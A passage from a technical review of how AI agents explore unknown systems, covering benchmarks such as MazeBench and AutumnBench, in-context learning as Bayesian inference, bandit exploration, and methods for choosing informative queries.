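| Reasoning effort | Basic harness, games won | Schema, games won | Basic harness, average of three runs | Schema, average of three runs |
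|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 16 | 20 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 | 18.0 | 20.3 |

The first two columns of results are the paper's main figures, each from a single run. The averages show that the perfect score at maximum effort was slightly lucky and that Schema's advantage at medium effort was even larger than the main figures suggest. The advantage shrinks as the model reasons more, apparently because Astra can then do much of the checking and planning within its reasoning.

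Schema helped on the hardest games, where Battleday and colleagues had found that more elaborate harnesses gave several models no advantage. Over all nine runs, it won 17 of 27 attempts at games in the top tier, compared with 5 for the basic harness. It also made exploration safer, because the agent could settle doubts before risking a life. At medium effort, Astra lost 34 lives with Schema and 96 without it. However, the basic harness has no code tool, so these results don't show how much of the gain Astra could have achieved with an ordinary coding harness.

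MazeBench tests whether a program stays useful over a long run. It has 256 rooms and 100 gems to collect. After 20,673 actions, Astra had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. By the end of the run it had 33, the same as the player in 22nd place on the human leaderboard, where the leaders have 80. Its program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions. When the researchers had the agent keep prose notes instead, the notes grew to 6,133 lines.

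One rule in that program was that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. The agent worked this out at around action 2,630. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a new room with an ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program, left the existing code unchanged and found a 38-action route to the gem. Every step went as predicted. The agent had long since lost the original observations from its context, but the rule was still in the program.

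### What replaying the history cannot catch

A program that passes the replay can still be wrong. In a deterministic game, a table listing every past observation and what followed it would pass, but it would predict nothing new. A better test of understanding is whether the program can predict steps the agent hasn't taken yet, as it did in the ice maze.

Replay would not have corrected the mistake in GemForge either. A program that predicts slag for every fusion of valuable gems is consistent with a history that contains one failed fusion, so only another query could refute it.

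The method also assumes that the rules stay the same. If they change partway through, as in *AdaExploreBench*, no simple program can fit both the old and the new observations. The agent has to write the change into its program or limit the replay to recent steps, which Schema allows. Systems that behave randomly cause a similar problem, because even the true rule will sometimes predict incorrectly, and a harness that stops at every incorrect prediction would interrupt good plans.

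### Knowing a rule and using it

An agent can record a rule correctly and still act badly. In Haunted Inn, one of the games in *Learn2Play Bench*, the player assigns guests to rooms and has to discover which arrangements are forbidden. One Opus 5 agent had learned that an actor must not stay next to a scholar, and that guests with lanterns must avoid the room with the mirror. It gave each guest a room that was safe at the time, but when the last actor arrived, no safe room was left.

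This is the same kind of mistake as choosing queries greedily, since each choice is fine by itself but spoils a later one. The agent recognised the problem and kept suitable rooms free in the next attempt. Its score rose from 100 to 115, out of a maximum of about 200, but the guests were different, so the better plan may not explain the increase.

The fifth level of ls20 gives a cleaner comparison. The player has to meet a moving marker at the right moment to rotate the symbol, and still have enough energy to reach the goal. Opus 4.8 began the level with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 recorded steps, but without the search tool it had to work out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With the tool it took 65. It knew the rules well at the start in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from planning.

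Good advice may not be enough either. When Epoch AI gave models a guide containing everything an experienced player could think of, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the board game's 21 objectives. A later guide with explicit steps helped more, which suggests that the models struggled to turn general advice into moves. A player who neglects threats loses cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round this way, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

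How much planning matters depends on the system. In *DiG-bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro could win nearly every game once it had a description of the rules, so planning was rarely the obstacle there.

### Testing knowledge separately from the game

A game score depends on both what an agent has learned and how well it plays. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure that separates learning from the test. The agent first explores a system without any goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. When the agent chooses to stop exploring, it gets a task in a modified version of the system. It knows the type of task in advance, but not the details.

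Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plants and a version of the game Nim. Each world has three tasks. In the prediction task, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing piece of the final picture from six options. In the change-detection task, a rule changes during play, and the agent has to say when. In the planning task, the agent has to make part of the grid match a given arrangement.

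The researchers recruited 517 people and tested five models from 2025, of which OpenAI's o3 did best with 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%. The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of the twenty people who attempted each problem, roughly the fourth-best result, so typical participants did worse. The researchers chose this measure on the grounds that many participants made little effort.

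Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction and 19.8% on detecting changes. Random guessing would get about 17% on prediction. An agent pressing random keys reached the goal in 39.9% of planning tasks when it had 1,000 steps, so some of them require little knowledge of the rules. The change-detection score may be the most revealing, because an agent can't notice a changed rule unless it knows the original.

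These scores are probably out of date, since models released by September 2026 did vastly better than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

Each world is a program with a set of conditional rules, and Warrier and colleagues also measured what share of these took effect at least once while an agent explored. People saw 92.5% of the rules take effect, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5% and o3 78.4%, yet o3 scored higher than Claude. Models that had seen more of a world's rules tended to do better in it, but the relationship was weak. Since the models saw around four fifths of the rules take effect but scored below 30%, their main difficulty must have been working out the rules from what they saw, or using them.

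People also reset every world to its starting state at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. This works as a controlled experiment, because repeating the same actions with one change shows what that change does. The models rarely repeated actions in this way. In the prediction task, the models also tended to keep their original rules, even when they had remarked that new observations contradicted those rules.

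To test how much perfect knowledge would help, the researchers built an agent that had the true program of every world. It still did worse than the human baseline on all three types of task, partly because it used simple methods. When planning, for example, it looked at most ten moves ahead, so it could not reach any goal further away.

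## In-context learning and exploration for reward

An agent investigating a system has to revise its beliefs after each answer and choose what to try next. Studies of in-context learning mostly concern belief revision. Researchers have often studied how agents choose what to try next using problems in which every action can earn a reward, and these require a somewhat different skill from querying for knowledge.

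### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that a language model learns from examples by inferring the hidden concept that connects them. In training, the model predicts documents that each keep to one subject and style, so it helps to work out early what kind of document it is reading. A prompt with worked examples calls for the same inference. An ideal predictor would calculate

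p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts it considers possible.

Suppose a prompt shows abc becoming cba. Reversing the string and sorting it into reverse alphabetical order both explain this. If the predictor assigns the two rules equal probability, it gives bac and cba a probability of one half each as the output for cab. A second example, in which cab becomes bac, rules out sorting.

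Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset. Both transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and an older kind of network learned from examples in context. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that their mathematical result covers only an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes, not arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The same paper cites controlled tests of small transformers whose predictions agreed with exact Bayesian ones.

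### Objections to the Bayesian account

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a condition that Bayesian predictions should meet when the order of observations carries no information, as is often the case. For example, a model given drug trial results for 50 patients can predict the result for patient 100 immediately, or it can first invent results for patients 51 to 99. The invented results contain no new evidence, so the prediction should stay the same on average. In tests on simple artificial data, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral violated this condition in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones.

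Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but a Bayesian predictor that allows for the possibility that order matters can also fail their test. Order nearly always matters in ordinary text, so the models may have applied assumptions that are reasonable for text to a different kind of data. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, notes that it is often unclear which Bayesian calculation a pretrained model should match. Geng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's scores plateau after about ten observations is less ambiguous, because their Bayesian program provided a definite standard.

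*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examines the probabilities that models state explicitly. One test checks whether these are consistent. If a model gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, someone could sell it a pair of bets that costs $1.10 and always pays $1. In another test, ProteinWorld, the model identifies the class of a fictional protein from a series of measurements, and the researchers compare its stated probabilities with the correct ones.

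Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct probabilities in cases that have no exact formula.

This doesn't settle the dispute about what happens inside a network when it predicts the next word, because a model that writes out Bayes' rule or runs it as a program is following a known procedure. But a correct belief is useful to an agent however the model arrives at it. A more important limitation is that ProteinWorld gives the model a finite list of classes, so it never has to come up with the right hypothesis itself.

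### Updating well and choosing well

Even a perfect Bayesian learner can end up with poor evidence. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the expected squared error of an in-context prediction into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap measures how far the model's prediction is from the ideal one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would have after seeing the same examples. Better reasoning can shrink only the Bayes gap, while reducing the posterior variance requires more examples or more informative ones. For example, an agent that submits only a's to the string machine has a large posterior variance, however well it reasons.

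Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two abilities separately with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing for the presses, and then names the biased button. Some buttons are blocked in each round.

Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the chance that A is biased rises to 37.5%, and if the player sees green, it falls to about 6%. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased. With perfect inference at the end, this strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

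To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded using the player's own presses. The shortfall from 67.8% is the player's *sampling loss*. Any further shortfall in the player's actual success rate is the *inference loss*. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at inference, but every model had a higher sampling loss than people.

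Some of this difference may arise because sampling losses varied less between models. But GPT-5 without extended reasoning had a real weakness, since it pressed buttons almost regardless of its earlier observations.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn to choose queries from passive data, such as text, when the data include other people's experiments. Sceptics have argued that passive data can't teach this skill because they show only which things occur together, not what an action would cause.

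In one study, researchers trained an agent to imitate an expert investigating systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influence others. Every episode had a new pattern of influences. The expert first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the effects. It then used what it learned to make one particular variable as large as possible. During training, the agent only learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own.

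In the training systems, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent choose its own actions in systems where the strongest influence on E came through D. The agent ran its experiments, found the new connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than did those of simple rules such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value.

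This worked only under certain conditions:

- The agent had to experiment during the test. It did much worse when it could only watch the variables change.
- The training data had to be varied. The main experiment used 1,277 patterns of influence. With 428 the agent coped less well with new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly.
- In a harder task with images, where the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, it learned much better if it also had to predict written explanations of the results.

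Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The four example games in its prompt rewarded only two of the three features. Chinchilla could then work out that the third feature earned the reward in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers argue that text contains many similar examples, because scientific articles and accounts of debugging describe what someone tried, what happened and why.

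The study shows that a model can learn to experiment from text, but not that it can learn to experiment efficiently this way. The expert in the main task tested every variable. In a version with ten variables, the agent learned to test only the five that were marked as relevant, but it didn't need to use one answer to choose the next query. Chinchilla also did worse when the expert in its examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer. Today's models also practise by interacting with environments, so their ability to experiment need not come from text alone.

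### Exploring and exploiting

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives rewards at its own unknown rate, and the player sees only the reward from the chosen arm. The player *exploits* by choosing the arm that currently looks best and *explores* by trying another to learn about it.

Suppose a player knows that arm A pays $1 with probability 0.6, and that arm B pays $1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. B's expected payment is 50 cents, so trying it once costs 10 cents on average compared with A. If B pays, the chance that it is the good version rises to 80% and its expected payment to 68 cents, so the player should stay with B. If it doesn't, its expected payment falls to 32 cents and the player should go back to A.

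Both outcomes are equally likely, so after trying B the player can expect 64 cents per round instead of 60. The extra 4 cents per round cover the initial cost if at least three more rounds remain. A *greedy* player, who always takes the arm that looks best, never tries B and so never learns whether it pays more.

Two standard algorithms avoid this mistake. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's observed average reward, with a larger bonus for arms it has tried less often. *Thompson sampling* draws a possible average reward for each arm from its current probability distribution for that arm, then plays the arm with the highest draw.

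### Prompts that made GPT-4 explore

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. Their main problem had five arms, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. They varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, replaced the list of past rounds with each arm's average reward, asked the model to reason first, or asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice.

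The table covers 100 rounds, with ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the expected reward from always playing a bad arm and 1 is the expected reward from always playing the best arm.

| Player | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half (%) | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0.47 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50 | 0.63 |
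| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, with hint, averages and reasoning | 0 | 0.47 |

The basic prompt has the highest median because some runs settled on the best arm early, but half of the runs had abandoned that arm. Abandoning the best arm loses more reward in longer games. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned much less than the standard algorithms. When it gave probabilities, it made the opposite mistake and kept playing all the arms about equally. Only the prompt in the last row avoided both mistakes.

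Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the averages were essential. In a comparison over 200 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in 12% of runs when it was given the full list and in 3% when it was given averages. Each condition had 40 runs, so the difference is between about five runs and one, and could be due to chance.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) gave models a full list of past rewards and asked for the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, so some of their failures on bandit tasks probably came from not using past rewards correctly. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. In a harder version, where the best arm also depended on numbers shown on a screen, even GPT-5.2, which had no code tool, did worse than simple linear regression.

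### Greedy choices and persuasive names

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues studied three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average when they used written reasoning. Without it, all three models tried about 25%. The smallest model also usually repeated an action that appeared many times in its record, whatever the reward.

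The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but even when they did, they chose the greedy action in about 60% of cases. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*. Training the models on rewards from such games narrowed the gap.

The names of the arms also matter. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, labelled either with random codes or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The misleading version swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The table shows *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, scaled so that 1 means always choosing the worst. Each arm gave the same reward every time.

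| Player | Random codes | Correct labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| UCB | 0.15 | – | – |

When the arms were labelled with random codes, Gemini and Qwen did about as well as the UCB algorithm, so they could explore. When the labels were misleading, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing an arm called "Highest" that gave the lowest reward. It was reasonable to trust the label at first, but trying each arm once would have shown that it was wrong. The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative, although subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best choice unchanged. They seem to have responded to whether a reward looked good rather than whether another arm might give more.

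### Open-ended games and noisy experiments

In a bandit problem the player chooses among a few arms, but in many problems the player also has to think of what to try. In the game Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared four models with 29,493 people. Over 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 made an average of 177 elements, compared with 42 for people, 35 for GPT-4o and 25 for the larger of two Llama models.

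The researchers distinguish two reasons for choosing an element. The player may have rarely used it (uncertainty), or it may open up many further combinations (*empowerment*). For instance, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. People and o1 took empowerment into account, while the other models largely ignored it and favoured elements they had seldom used.

Little Alchemy mostly rewards knowledge of the world, since its recipes tend to follow common sense. Lists of them are also easy to find online, so o1 may have memorized some. o1's score is therefore weak evidence that it could explore a system with unfamiliar rules.

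*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests more recent models on a simulated search for a good protein. The agent can make 60 measurements and must then choose one of 160,000 candidates. Measurements contain random error, so a high value may be luck, and the agent must decide whether to remeasure a candidate or try a new one. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The table covers an artificial set of candidates and a real protein, GB1. The best candidate in each is worth 8.76.

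| Player | Repeat measurements, artificial (%) | Value of final choice, artificial | Repeat measurements, GB1 (%) | Value of final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 7.62 | 63 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 7.70 | 92 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91 | 7.76 | 96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 7.67 | 19 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7.69 | 11 | 4.90 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24 | 7.87 | 1 | 6.09 |

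On the artificial set, the models behaved very differently but ended with almost equally good candidates. All did slightly worse than the fixed rule, which tries small changes to its best candidate so far. The comparison favours the rule a little, because the researchers chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best.

On GB1, the two models that repeated over 90% of their measurements did very badly. DeepSeek tried only 2.4 different candidates on average. The repetition happened mainly because most new candidates the agents proposed were unusable, rather than because the models were too cautious. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, both models repeated less and chose much better.

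### When more knowledge no longer pays

A reward-seeking player should stop exploring once what it could still learn would add less reward than it would give up by exploring. Suppose arm B in the earlier example instead pays with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.1, while A still pays with probability 0.6. B is worse than A in both cases, so the player should never try it, no matter how many rounds are left.

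Someone who wants to know how the two arms work should instead try B. Each try of B provides about 0.15 bits of information at first, while A provides none because its rate is already known. An agent querying for knowledge should continue until it has identified the rule or run out of budget, even if the remaining details don't affect reward.

A model that chooses greedily in a bandit may be trying to earn immediate rewards and doing so badly, so its choice is not direct evidence of poor querying. The button game of Guiomar and colleagues is better evidence because pressing a button earned no reward.

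Many games, including those in ARC-AGI-3, mix the two aims. Stopping exploration too soon can also reduce the reward an agent earns. *Learn2Play Bench* reports that agents often repeat a strategy that partly works instead of looking for a better one, as one agent did in GemForge.

### Whether capable agents must contain a model

An agent that pursues many different goals has more reason to learn how its environment works. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. They mean that an observer could work out how the environment responds to actions just from the choices the agent makes when given different goals.

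For example, suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for the next ten pushes: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. If k is 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success. If k is 7, the first has a 62% chance. A competent agent therefore chooses the second goal when k is 6 and the first when k is 7, and the observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. The estimate is more precise for agents that are more reliable and can pursue longer goals.

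The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. Many hidden systems break at least one of these assumptions. In Model Auditor, the agent can't see the machine's state, and the rules in *AdaExploreBench* change without notice. The agent must also perform close to optimally on goals that take many steps. The result doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate goals.

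Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent knows any explicit rule. The observer recovers a table with the probability of each next state after each action. An agent could behave as if it had such a table without being able to state the rule behind it, just as someone could classify strings correctly without being able to say "more a's than b's". The theorem also describes an agent that is already competent, so it doesn't establish how many queries the agent needed to become competent.

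The argument depends on the range of goals. A player that only wants money from the two arms can ignore B once the player is certain that A pays more. But if the player might later have to bet on whether B will pay twice in a row, it also needs to know B's rate.

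## Training and tools that improve the choice of queries

A language model can make more informative queries if a separate program calculates which query to make, or if developers train the model to choose better ones itself. Using a separate program works with existing models but adds time to every step, while training does most of the computation before the model is used.

### Scoring questions against sampled boards

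Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tested outside calculation on a version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*. A player called the Captain has to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain ship is longer than three squares. Another player, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. The Captain already knows the rules, so the game involves searching for a hidden item rather than a hidden rule.

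There are too many possible boards to list, so a program draws a sample of boards that match the squares already revealed. Each board has a weight that represents its probability. The language model suggests up to ten questions, and each becomes a short Python program. Running it on each sampled board gives a "yes" or "no" answer, and the question's expected information gain is calculated from the total weight of the boards giving each answer.

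The calculation assumes that the Spotter gives a wrong answer one time in ten. Suppose 100 boards have equal weights, and 50 of them predict "yes" to a question. The question's expected information gain is then 0.531 bits, the maximum at this error rate. If the Spotter says yes, the program multiplies the weights of those 50 boards by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1, so the 50 boards now have 90% of the total weight. If only 10 boards predicted "yes", the question's expected information gain would be 0.21 bits.

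The program also uses the weights to choose shots. It picks the square most likely to contain a ship. It asks a question first only if the answer should improve the chance of a hit enough to justify waiting a turn.

Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games between pairs of people, then had models play as Captain on the same 18 boards. One Captain beat another if it sank all the ships in fewer shots. Llama 4 Scout, a small model, won 8% of comparisons against people by itself and 82% with the program. The program also raised its win rate against GPT-5 from 0% to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

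These comparisons did not account for the number of questions asked, which probably made people look worse. People used only about eight of their 15 allowed questions, and pairs who asked more tended to do better.

The program raised the average expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, and the best average was 94% of the 0.531-bit maximum. It also almost eliminated questions whose answers could provide no information, which had made up 18.5% of Scout's questions. Scout's targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots, was 0.37 without the program and 0.76 with the full program. The score rose by less than 0.03 when the program chose only the questions, and by much more when it also worked out what the answers implied about where to shoot.

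GPT-5 scored 0.72 by itself and did not play significantly better when the program chose its questions or shots, perhaps because its own reasoning already did much of what the program does.

### Hypotheses from the language model

A programmer can write code that generates Battleship boards, but no such generator exists for twenty questions, where the answer might be any animal or celebrity. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the language model list possible answers. The software then uses the model to check whether each candidate fits the answers to all the earlier questions, and discards those that don't.

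Next, the model proposes questions, and the software obtains the model's probability of a "yes" for each remaining candidate. The software uses these probabilities to calculate both terms of the information-gain formula. For example, the answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.17 would remain if the person's identity were known, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. For the question of whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the two values are 0.89 and 0.88. The expected gain is only 0.01 bits because the answer is hard to predict even for a known person.

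The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found the answer within 20 questions. There were 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals (%) | Celebrities (%) | Things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model reasons, then asks | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, candidates not checked against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM, model picks the question | 70 | 50 | 42 |
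| BED-LLM, only the first term of the formula | 88 | 64 | 49 |

Checking the candidates made the biggest difference. Without it, the method did worse than GPT-4o alone on animals and things, because the model kept listing candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. The model also succeeded much less often when it had the same candidate questions but had to pick the most informative one without the explicit calculation.

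Piriyakulkij and colleagues apply a similar procedure to hidden rules. After each experiment, their language model receives all the current hypotheses and revises some of them. The method then drops improbable hypotheses and duplicates probable ones. They tested it on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one follows a hidden rule. The researchers aimed to predict human behaviour, so the results don't show how efficiently the method could find a rule. They avoided reasoning models, arguing that training for one best answer is a poor fit for a method that needs many plausible ones.

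### The form of a law and its parameters

An experiment can help show which formula is right or what numbers belong in it. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or it may attach to the enzyme somewhere else. Each possibility has its own formula, and both formulas may fit the first measurements. Adding a large amount of the molecule distinguishes them, because it crowds out a competing drug but not one attached elsewhere.

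Their method, published in October 2026, scores each experiment by how much information it should provide about both the form of the law and its parameters. For example, suppose a law is either y = kx or y = kx², k is either 1 or 2, all four possibilities are equally likely, and measurements have no error.

| Input x | Possible results | Information about the form (bits) | Information about k, once the form is known (bits) | Total (bits) |
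|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4 or 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 or 18 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A single measurement at x = 3 identifies the law, but a score based only on the parameters would rate the three inputs equally. Once only one form remains plausible, a score based only on the form would be zero for every input, and the agent would have to choose based on the parameters.

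In the full method, Claude Opus 5.5 proposes the forms, and a numerical program fits their parameters. The program also calculates each form's *evidence*, the probability it gives to the observations, averaged over the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand. Needlessly flexible forms score lower because they spread their probability over many results that did not occur. The program keeps the forms with the most evidence, chooses the next experiment, and reports to Opus 5.5 where the current formulas fit badly.

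An earlier benchmark, *BoxingGym* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), tested how well models choose experiments on simulated systems, including ecological processes. According to Yuh and colleagues, its results showed no consistent benefit from giving a language model a statistical model.

The new method had the lowest final prediction error on *BoxingGym*, *NewtonBench*, a set of enzyme reactions and the force laws from *DiscoverPhysics*. Yuh and colleagues tested which steps helped by giving every version of the method the same 20 random observations and 12 candidate forms, one of which was correct.

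| Version | Prediction error (direct prediction = 1) | Correct form chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 predicts directly | 1.00 | – |
| Opus 5.5 chooses the form and parameters | 0.61 | 79.3 |
| Opus 5.5 chooses the form, program fits the parameters | 0.37 | 79.3 |
| Program chooses the form and fits the parameters | 0.21 | 84.8 |

The results behind the average vary widely between benchmarks. Letting the program choose the form raised the share of correct choices on *BoxingGym* from 18.5% to 63.0% but lowered it on *NewtonBench* from 90.0% to 78.6%.

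These figures may also explain why Gandhi and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Careful fitting may be useless or even harmful if the formula is wrong. On *BoxingGym*, the error was 39% higher than with direct prediction when Opus 5.5 chose the formula and the program fitted the parameters, but 33% lower when the program also chose the formula.

The evidence that the method chooses experiments well is weaker. On the enzyme reactions, it ended with a lower error than random experiments did. On the force laws, it improved sooner, but random experiments nearly caught up. Mandve and Fernando likewise found that random measurements did about as well as selected ones on *NewtonBench*. In problems like these, a few well-spread measurements may provide most of the information needed.

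### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian program

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) uses a small program, the *teacher*, to train a language model, the *student*. The researchers wrote the teacher to update a belief after each answer and ask the query with the highest expected information gain. They ran it on thousands of generated puzzles, then trained the student, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the records of those runs.

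The puzzles came from three tasks in Multi-Turn Puzzles, a 2025 benchmark. In the first, the student tests three hidden circuits and must then give their outputs for all 24 possible inputs. In the second, it asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. In the third, it must find a hidden word in a list of 40.

One kind of training record contained only the teacher's queries and final decisions, while the other also included the teacher's written belief. For circuits, this belief gave the probability of a 1 for each output. For films, it listed the estimated weights of eight attributes and, before the recommendation, a score for every film. For words, it was a letter-by-letter check of the remaining candidates.

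| Task and measure | Before training | Trained on actions only | Trained on actions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, all outputs correct (%) | 0.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Films, best one recommended (%) | 3.2 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| Words, average number of guesses | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Copying the teacher's actions was enough for the circuits because 18 of the 24 outputs come directly from the queries. The student has to put those outputs in the right places and deduce the other six. Recommending a film requires much more calculation. The student has to estimate eight weights from ten comparisons, use them to score 40 films, and pick the highest, but the teacher's actions show only the result of that calculation.

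Two further tests confirmed that the film student's main problem was using the answers. When it received the teacher's questions and answers and only had to recommend a film, its success rate stayed at 8.5%. When a near-exact Bayesian program made the recommendation from the student's own questions and answers, the rate was 30.5%.

In the word game, the student that had learned only from actions had a similar problem. Its first three guesses left only one possible word in 96% of games, yet it failed to find the word within 40 guesses in 155 of the 400 games. Writing down the remaining candidates reduced these failures to nine. In seven of the nine, the student mistakenly crossed out the correct word and then repeated another guess until the game ended. The teacher never made this mistake, so the training records contained no examples of recovering from it.

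The quality of the teacher's queries mattered too. When trained on actions only, students that copied random queries solved 50% of the circuit puzzles, while those that copied the most informative queries solved 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, was a poor substitute for the Bayesian program as a teacher. It solved only 0.2% of the circuit puzzles it played, and its student solved none.

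However, a more exact teacher did not always produce a better student. On the circuits, a teacher with exact Bayesian inference was just as successful as the ordinary one, but its action-only student solved only 64%. The researchers suspect that this teacher chose less predictably among equally good queries, which made it harder to imitate. They trained each student only once, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

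### Rewarding informative questions

A model can also learn from its own questions. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. "Amortising" means doing the heavy calculation during training so that the model can ask good questions later without it.

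Two Qwen2.5 models were trained to play the game Twenty Questions, with 1,000 targets in 20 categories. Questions with a high expected information gain, calculated as in *BED-LLM*, earned more reward. A correct guess earned 5 points, and any other question lost 1 point. The table shows the success rates on two categories left out of training.

| Model and category | Before training (%) | After training (%) | BED-LLM (%) |
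|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

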